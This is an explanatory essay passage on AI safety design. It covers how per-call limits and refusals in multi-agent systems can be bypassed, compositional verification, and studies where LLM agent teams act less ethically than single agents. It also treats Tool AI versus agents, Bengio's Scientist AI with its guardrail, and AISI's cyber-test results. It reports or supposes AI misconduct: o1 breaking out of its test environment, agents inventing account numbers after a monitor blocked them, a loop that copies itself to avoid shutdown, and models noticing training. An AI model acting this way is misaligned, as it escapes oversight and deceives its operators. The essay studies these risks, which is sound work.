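One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. Nobody knows for certain what destroyed it, but *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely sequence. Each landing leg had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground. After touchdown, the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds or the lander might tip over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The engineers who worked on the legs expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention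 it, so the programmers didn't allow for it. At a height of 40 metres, the software started using the sensor data, took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres a second (about 80 kilometres an hour).

The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, so making either more reliable would not have helped. A backup running the same program would not have helped either. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as designed, when they received the same unexpected input. Networks in which one copy of a model checks another have a similar weakness.

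Conversely, a system with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers ensure that every failure leaves it in a harmless state. Safety therefore depends a lot on how people connect the parts.

### A spending limit that doesn't limit spending

Suppose a company has a payment service that spends at most $100 each time another program calls it. The service keeps no memory between calls, so it can't carry out a plan that takes several days. Both limits would reassure an inspector.

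The company then connects the service to an orchestrator that has a memory and can call it as often as it likes. To spend $1 million, the orchestrator calls the service 10,000 times. At one call a second, this takes less than three hours. The orchestrator also records what it has bought so far and includes the relevant details in each new request. The whole system can now follow a long plan and spend without limit, although every payment still obeys the rule. With N calls, the most it can spend is

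$100 × N,

and nothing in the payment service limits N. Drexler's two-second translator is open to the same problem, because an orchestrator could call it all year.

Some limits on a single call still hold across many calls. If the service pays only approved suppliers, no number of calls will make it pay anyone else, because the rule applies to every payment. But a limit on how much each call can pay does little to limit the total. Even the supplier rule protects the company only if the orchestrator has no other way to pay, such as a credit card and a web browser.

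A different problem comes from combining abilities. One agent reads salary records to answer employees' questions, and another posts updates on the company's public website. Neither can publish salaries by itself. If they exchange messages, together they can, perhaps by accident. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, expresses this as a small theorem. Let u₁ and u₂ be two abilities and f a forbidden result that requires both. If R(X) is everything that an agent with the abilities X can reach, then

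R({u₁}) = {u₁} and R({u₂}) = {u₂}, but R({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent passes a check for f on its own, but the two together fail it. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this for decades. Dependencies like this are common. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed two or more things at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often danger arises.

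A computer can quickly work out everything a group of agents can do if it has a complete list of their abilities and of what those abilities jointly make possible. Writing the list is harder, especially for general models, because even their developers discover their abilities only gradually.

### Proving that a whole is safe

Engineers do have a formal method for proving that a system is safe by examining its parts. It is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and it works by stating what each part needs from the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ to mean that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. The simplest rule, which Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, explain for self-driving vehicles, has two premises and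 a conclusion:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: component M₁ ensures property P if A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the rest of the system, M₂, ensures A without further assumptions.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two running together ensure P.

In the spending example, M₁ is the payment service and P is the property that the company spends no more than $5,000 a day. The service can guarantee P under assumption A, that it receives at most 50 calls a day. M₂ is everything that can call the service. If all calls pass through a simple counter that blocks any call after the fiftieth each day, an engineer can prove A, and P follows. If M₂ is a language model with an instruction to make no more than 50 calls, nobody can prove A, even if the model nearly always follows it.

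Components can also rely on each other. Suppose two agents share the $5,000, and each stays under $2,500 as long as the other has done so up to that point. Neither has overspent at the start, and neither can be the first to overspend, so neither ever does. This argument isn't circular, because each agent's guarantee depends only on what the other did earlier.

The method needs a complete account of the components and their connections, an exact statement of the harm to prevent, and evidence that each component meets its guarantee. This evidence is hard to get for learned components. In one of Păsăreanu and colleagues' examples, a car must stop within three seconds if a traffic light is red. Engineers can prove that the brakes respond correctly when the camera system reports a red light. But the camera system uses a neural network, and a tiny change to an image can make it report a red light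 as green.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore prove guarantees only for groups of inputs that resemble known examples. For a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions, they found 177 such groups. They proved that the network never gives wrong advice in 125 of them, but could rule out only particular kinds of wrong advice in the other 52. For any other input, a monitor has to switch the system to a safe fallback. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates the minimum that the rest of an aircraft system needs from it. A monitor can then check that requirement during operation.

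This works because an aircraft has a fixed design and somebody can define a collision. An open network of language-model agents has neither advantage. Agents join and leave, their developers update them, and each may start using new tools at any time. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found none that could verify complete, open-ended plans at scale. Proofs in advance require a fixed and finite workflow, but these agents plan as they go.

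Stating the harm exactly is also difficult. When language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation would give false confidence.

Checking each action as it happens is more practical. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that govern an agent's calls to its tools. For example, a contract can guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within an authorised limit, provided that another service supplies valid authorisations. But a monitor that checks single actions can't take into account what the agent will do next. In a study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, monitors blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely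 and correctly. When a monitor blocked the proper route, the agents often invented account numbers and tried again. The study used only two open models, and nobody has repeated it.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Since 2025, several research groups have compared teams of language models with the same models working alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals, in scenarios based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies, and two asked for software. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single copy did, but behaved less ethically. On a seven-point ethics scale for the proposals, the single model scored 2.92 points higher. The single model refused more often, but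 the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded.

Splitting up the work seems to have caused much of this. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents with broader roles objected or refused, but the other agents stopped emailing them and carried on.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause in more detail. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. This was impossible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

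(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving lives, and they knew that a missed case was fatal.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. On another task, where a news recommender had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

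Better models don't reliably solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues had found that upgrading to Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap on the sepsis task but left it unchanged on the news task. In the later experiment, which organised its teams differently, three newer models again had large gaps on sepsis, while a fourth, Sonnet 4.6, had a gap of only about 1 point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on sepsis, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent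 responsible for them, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level.

These tasks forced a conflict between goals, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams behave badly. The evidence also comes mostly from Claude models. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

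Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports this in agents that appeared unbiased when tested alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups in which pairs of agents scored points for choosing the same word. Individual agents from four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his". The outcome became more predictable in larger groups, and past a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, it was always the same. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and concludes that larger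 groups are probably at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50. The same effect could matter for safety if hundreds of agents had to agree on which warning to ignore.

None of these teams had a malicious member, but a 2025 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that people can also combine two individually safe models for misuse that neither would reliably support alone.

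### What a component's own design can do

A component's design can limit the whole system only where the system cannot bypass that component. How much this protects depends on the kind of limit.

The most dependable limit on a component is a skill it lacks. A theorem prover that can't write code won't write any, no matter who calls it. But the whole system can still write code if another component can. Spera's claim that better component design can't fix the problem of combined abilities is too strong, because the network can't produce the forbidden result if all its agents lack the same required ability. In an open network, though, no single developer can ensure that.

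Limits at a component's interface apply to everything that passes through it, and they work best when the component controls something scarce. If only the payment service has the company's bank password, it can keep a running total and block payments beyond $5,000 a day. The service would then need memory, although its lack of memory had looked like a safety feature. Similarly, a program that allocates chips could stop an oversized training run no matter which agent wrote the training code.

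Refusal is weaker, because a component can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and an orchestrator can divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks. It can also ask someone else. Suppose 20 independent components could do a job and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so the orchestrator finds a willing one about 88 per cent of the time. If all 20 ran on the same model, they would tend to refuse the same requests, and the chance that all refused could be close to 90 per cent. Similarity makes copies poor at catching each other's mistakes, but it makes their refusals harder to avoid.

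How easily others can replace a component therefore matters as much as how its developer built it, and it matters just as much for a law that restricts one kind of component. If the code writer in a self-improving loop refuses to work on training programs and the next-best one is almost as good, the refusal slows the loop very little. If the replacement is much worse, the loop slows down, perhaps long enough for people to notice what it is doing. A developer can make its component harder to replace by building one that is both careful and clearly better than its rivals, but only until a less careful competitor catches up.

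## Tool AI and Scientist AI: superhuman systems that answer but do not act

Drexler hoped to keep AI services safe by giving each one a small, bounded job. Another proposal would let a superhuman system answer questions about any subject, from protein chemistry to military strategy, but would not let it act on the answers. If this works, a system could be far more capable than any person, never improve itself, and still be benign.

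### A tool that displays its plan

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. One of his complaints, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, so the driver decides whether to follow one.

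Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) quotes Karnofsky's definitions, which have two steps:

1. Both systems calculate which action A would do most to raise some quantity P, given a set of data.
2. A tool explains the result, including what A is, what it would probably lead to on the way, and which other actions would score well. An agent carries out A.

Suppose the task is to prevent human suffering, and the calculation produces two plans: killing everyone and curing every disease. Anyone who reads a tool's report will reject the first plan, but an agent might carry it out. A tool is appealing because a person can catch the mistakes, so P doesn't have to be perfect. This assumes that people can understand a plan well enough to see what is wrong with it, and that they keep making the decisions.

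### Finding the plan is already the powerful part

A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that step 1 contains most of the difficulty and much of the danger.

Karnofsky sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. No real planner can do that, even for road routes. One standard shortcut, weighted A* search, guarantees only a route within a fixed factor of the best. If the factor is 1.2 and the best route takes 10 hours, the program may return one that takes 12. The route it returns depends on the details of the search as well as the goal, so knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the plan.

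Harder problems require original research. It took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A tool that was better than people at planning in general would also need to do original research and write its own software. It would therefore have most of the skills that make a superhuman agent worrying, even if it only displayed its results.

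People also can't check every plan. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can work out by hand whether the protein will fold as predicted, but a laboratory could make the protein and test it. Testing helps much less with a plan that people can try only once, such as a change to a country's whole financial system.

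Asking for plans that people can understand causes a different problem. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the builders score reports on accuracy, this one does well because its prediction came true. Scoring them on outcomes instead can let a useful falsehood score higher than the truth.

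An essay from the same debate, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, replies that a tool would find its answer in one step and present it in another, so nothing would select the wording for its effect on the reader. Drexler's adviser, scored only on how good a plan would be if the client followed it, relies on a similar separation. This separation answers the disease example well, but it doesn't make plans easier to check. Yudkowsky's example assumes that the system chooses its output for the effects it will have, and Scientist AI is meant to remove that kind of choice.

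### Would tools stay tools?

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent. The market argument is mostly that waiting for human approval slows tools down. An agent that takes 1,000 steps of one second each finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step, the approvals add more than eight hours. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking; a car's stability control, for example, can't wait for the driver to accept a suggestion.

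The argument about intelligence is that an agent can learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which experiment to run next, while a tool can learn only from the data it is given. AlphaZero is a small example, because it learned from games that its own moves produced.

Gwern's market argument assumes that customers care more about speed than control and that no law stops them. It has held up well so far, as AI companies now sell agents that work for hours. The learning argument assumes that acting is the best way to gain intelligence. The evidence for this is mixed, since language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, but reinforcement learning has added much of their skill at long tasks.

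Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by considering which plans a tool would recommend. The best plan uses the available resources well, and the AI system is one of those resources, so a tool could end up recommending its own conversion into an agent. If asked how a hospital should cure a disease, it might propose that the hospital connect it to the laboratory and let it run the work. Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. It assumes that the tool's search considers plans that use the tool itself, and that somebody then follows the recommendation. Builders could exclude such plans, but they would lose some of the most effective ones.

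More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, has argued that builders may not get to choose whether an AI remains a tool, because training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a system trained to succeed at tasks will remain a tool, but it is weaker for a system whose training never rewards success at a task.

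### How Scientist AI answers a question

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, greatly restricts the affordances, and is meant to have no goals.

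It has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each in the form of causes and effects, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by weighing the theories. If D is the data, X the question with its context, Y a possible answer and T a theory, the ideal answer is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. For example, suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new mixture will explode. One theory has a probability of 95 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosion. A rival theory has a probability of 5 per cent and implies an 80 per cent chance. The answer is

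0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 per cent. A system that used only its favourite theory would have given 0.1 per cent, and the chemist might have gone ahead.

The output is a probability, and only one value is correct for a given set of data and starting assumptions. The system therefore cannot choose an answer for its effect, whereas a planner can choose among many acceptable plans.

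Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes the aim of Scientist AI as a system that is "completely non-agentic" and stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory from one answer to the next. Such a system can't keep notes on a secret plan. But the same network answers every question, so a bias in its weights would still affect all the answers in the same direction. The design therefore depends on how people train the network.

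### Training it not to imitate or steer

Ordinary language models learn from text by people who have goals and sometimes lie, so they may learn to imitate the goals and the lying. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes relabelling the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be labelled as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that somebody made. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. Whether the claim is true would be a separate, unobserved variable, and the system would have to estimate the probability that it is.

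This lets the system learn about goals and lies without acquiring goals or lying, much as Bengio's psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one. In this version, a network called the Predictor assigns the probabilities, and another part, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might help explain the question.

The other requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The footballer could make the forecast accurate by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Training a predictor on how its published forecasts turned out would reward the same trick. Developers therefore have to finalize the data before training starts. They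 can include later events in the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically. If two futures are equally likely at the outset, training should work the same way when their labels are swapped. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can pull the number towards +5 on one side of 0 only if it pulls equally towards −5 on the other, so it can't bring the number to +5 from everywhere. The symmetry rules out many kinds of steering but not all of them, because the predictor could still bring the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

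Some forecasts change the outcome even if nobody intends it. If q is the published probability, a consistent forecast satisfies

q = P(event | the system publishes q).

Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing keeps its customers calm, and the chance is then 5 per cent. A forecast of 95 per cent starts a run on the bank, which raises the chance to 95 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate once issued, so the system needs another way to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose by following a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. That seems right, but it means that even a system that only answers questions sometimes needs a goal in some part of it.

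### Why more computing power should make it safer

Making an agent more capable can make a badly specified goal more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues retell the story of a nail factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A more capable agent would find such loopholes faster and might also hide them better.

Scientist AI should behave differently because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power brings the network closer to that solution, which leaves less room for hidden goals because they would cause errors in the probabilities.

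The argument is sound, but it covers only errors that come from too little computation. If the data contain nothing about a new hazard, even a perfect calculation will miss it. Finite training also stops short of the best solution, and the network could be dangerous before reaching it. More computing power makes the answers more accurate for every user, including those with bad intentions.

### The guardrail

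A scaffold around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have defined, first if it releases the answer and then if it withholds it. The increase in risk is

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and negative values count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system gives no prediction.

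In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without releasing it were 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.75, meaning that release makes the odds of harm about 42 times as high, and the scaffold would withhold the answer.

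As with the $100 payments, limiting the risk from each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million becomes about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine in this way, and they list safety over the whole series of answers as a separate assumption. The Predictor has no memory, which helps to prevent hidden plans but makes this harm harder to notice. The scaffold can include earlier questions in its risk estimate, but only if it keeps a record of them.

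### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

Its main theoretical result, published in July 2026, is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of H too far even with the guardrail in place:

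P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If we sort all the networks that training could start from into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it has to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

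0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. As with Drexler's ten critics, though, the mistakes could have a common cause. If one misunderstanding caused all 10,000, the share could be close to 1 per cent. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous networks.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but a failed search wouldn't show that R is small. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for clarifying what LawZero still has to establish.

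A simpler result avoids the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal one, and the guarded system becomes as safe as the ideal one would be. However, this does not guarantee anything about a network after any particular amount of training.

The practical work is at a much earlier stage. The July paper sets out requirements for relabelling the data but no finished method. As of November 2026, LawZero's research page presents theory, overviews and one experiment on existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. In that experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is being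 trained and behave differently. That possibility is a reason to want safety arguments that don't rely entirely on testing, but the experiment isn't evidence that LawZero's design works.

### How a short program makes it an agent

Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in the last step, so replacing the instruction to report the best action with an instruction to carry it out turns one into the other. The same change works on Scientist AI. A programmer who wants to achieve a goal G could write this loop:

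1. Have an ordinary language model suggest possible actions.
2. For each action, query the Predictor for the probability of G, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

The Predictor still has no goals or memory, but the program contains the goal and the record serves as memory. The Predictor, program and record together are an agent by any reasonable definition, and a more accurate Predictor makes that agent more capable.

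Dangerous subgoals can come back in the same way. Suppose G is the approval of a new drug within ten years. The Predictor gives a probability of 40 per cent if the operators can switch the loop off, and 43 per cent if the loop first copies itself to another company's servers, where budget cuts can't end the project. Both figures could be accurate, and step 3 would still select the plan that includes copying because its probability is higher.

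The loop can only be as good as the actions suggested to it, so it won't automatically be a brilliant planner. But good language models are widely available to suggest them, and the rest of the program is short, so the conversion would take far less work than building the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues accept this, writing that the whole system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not", and they leave the safety of such systems to future work. They propose that any agency should sit in the scaffold, in code that people can read and audit, and that the Predictor should check every action before it happens. Such a system would be easier to inspect than an ordinary agent because its goal would be in the program rather than somewhere in billions of weights. In the drug example, a guardrail that counts escape from human control as harm should block the copy.

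They give a similar answer to the worry that a system without goals can't compete. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor as evidence, as long as developers judge these steps by whether they improve the Predictor's accuracy. This restores some of the advantages that Gwern attributes to agents. Training the Predictor on the consequences of its own actions is still ruled out, and nobody will know how much capability is lost by ruling it out until someone trains a Predictor at scale.

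### Checking agents that others build

The guardrail could also check agents that other companies have built. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would first estimate the chance of serious damage. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start with a guardrail built by further training an existing model, and later to train a full Scientist AI from scratch. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and controls on what the wider system can do.

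Other layers are necessary because an agent that searches hard for effective actions is also searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail passes one harmful action in 500, so two get through. If those two are also the most effective actions, the agent will choose one of them, even though the guardrail blocks 99.8 per cent of the harmful ones. KataGo's opponents found its rare blind spots through a similar search.

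The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. This protects the Predictor's honesty, but an agent can still cause any harm the definition leaves out.

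Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe for a chatbot, but if the guardrail blocks an adjustment by an agent that balances a power grid, the grid may black out. Such an agent would need a safe fallback.

### Designing the next AI system

Scientist AI could also contribute to recursive improvement, and its designers intend it to. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed three main uses: speeding up science, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping people build smarter AI systems, including superintelligent ones, more safely.

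To use the Predictor to improve AI, researchers would describe several designs and ask for the probability that each one beats the current model. They would then build the most promising design and repeat the process. The Predictor never modifies itself and has no preference between the designs, but the loop could still produce better and better AI.

A Predictor might even supply the research judgement that AI laboratories still need people for. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 possible experiments, of which 50 are worthwhile, and it can run only 50. If it chose at random, it would find two or three of the worthwhile ones. If a Predictor ranked the experiments well, the laboratory might find most of them. This would help most where AI already did the other steps of the research.

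The designers argue that using agents for this work would be more dangerous, because an agent with hidden goals could design a successor that shares them, while a Predictor without goals has none to pass on. That is a good reason to prefer the Predictor, but using one doesn't slow the loop or stop people from asking for a better agent instead of a better Predictor.

Repeated rounds could also weaken the training rule. Developers are not supposed to choose between versions based on what happened after release. A company that kept the versions its customers liked best would be doing this, even if each training run followed the rules. After enough rounds, the remaining versions might be those that tell customers what they want to hear.

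### Honest answers to harmful questions

If the training works, Scientist AI would be benign in itself because it would pursue no goals. That would be a major achievement, since nobody can currently show this for a frontier model. Other tools could also be benign in this way, but only if their training didn't accidentally give them goals.

Honesty protects people from an AI that would deceive them, but not from a user who wants to cause harm. Bengio's statement to 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety" therefore applies to the first risk but not the second. LawZero accepts that its training produces a system that is "neither sycophant nor schemer" but not a saint either, and its safety theorem does not cover deliberate misuse.

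Only the guardrail is left to stop such users, and it is part of the scaffold, not the Predictor. Anyone who stole the Predictor's weights could run it without the scaffold and get the same accurate answers, including those the guardrail would have withheld.

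## Harm from superhuman systems that do not improve themselves

Misuse of a stolen Predictor is one example of how a system whose weights never change could do harm. There are four routes:

- **Misuse.** People use it to do harm on purpose.
- **Errors at scale.** It makes a mistake that nobody intended, either very often or somewhere critical.
- **Misaligned goals.** It pursues ends that its operators would reject, and it is already capable enough to do great damage.
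- **A dangerous successor.** It helps to build a more dangerous system.

Self-improvement could make all four worse, mainly because it removes the chance to test a new version before anyone uses it. A company has that chance when it replaces one fixed model with a better one, but a system that improved itself while in use could become dangerous between two tests. Testing before use helps little, though, if the tests miss something or the company ignores the results.

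### Misuse: breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier test network, and nobody had planted a way in for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

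| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Skilled people might also be able to break into it, but they would be very unlikely to do it for as little as $168.

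GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be mostly luck. If its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

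The models did not retrain themselves to do any of this. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The progress since then came from companies training new models. AI probably helped them, but a rule against finished models modifying themselves would not have changed the result.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The released models have safeguards against such requests, but safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats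 with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Why some narrow skills are hazardous

GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model, so it doesn't show whether a narrow system could be as dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that one could, and gives biology as the obvious example. An expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities.

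Two kinds of narrow biological model can pose different risks even if both are superhuman and neither has goals of its own. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes a protein sequence that the user already has and returns its likely shape. A design model proposes new molecules or sequences with properties that the user asks for. The design model is more hazardous because it can search for a harmful property as readily as for a useful one. A malicious user who had only the predictor would still have to find out what to make.

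However, the predictor could contribute to harm if someone used it to check another tool's designs. How much any tool helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can already do. Suppose an attack requires four steps and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success at each. The attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and a tool that makes one step certain raises this to 1 in 1,000. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance at each of the other three steps, the same tool would raise the overall chance from about 7 per cent to 73 per cent.

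A narrow skill is most hazardous when it supplies the step that attackers lack, the harm can spread far, and defenders cannot respond in time. A stolen password may affect only one company, which can reset it, whereas an infectious disease can spread widely and cannot be recalled. Superhuman chess skill carries little risk by any of these measures because a chess move has no effect outside the game.

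Some tasks that look narrow require broad abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a proposal to build an AI that only persuades politicians to ban dangerous AI. It objects that superhuman persuasion would require a detailed understanding of people and the world, and that the same abilities would work on other problems. This seems right, so limiting an AI to talking provides much less assurance of safety than limiting it to playing chess.

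### Errors that repeat

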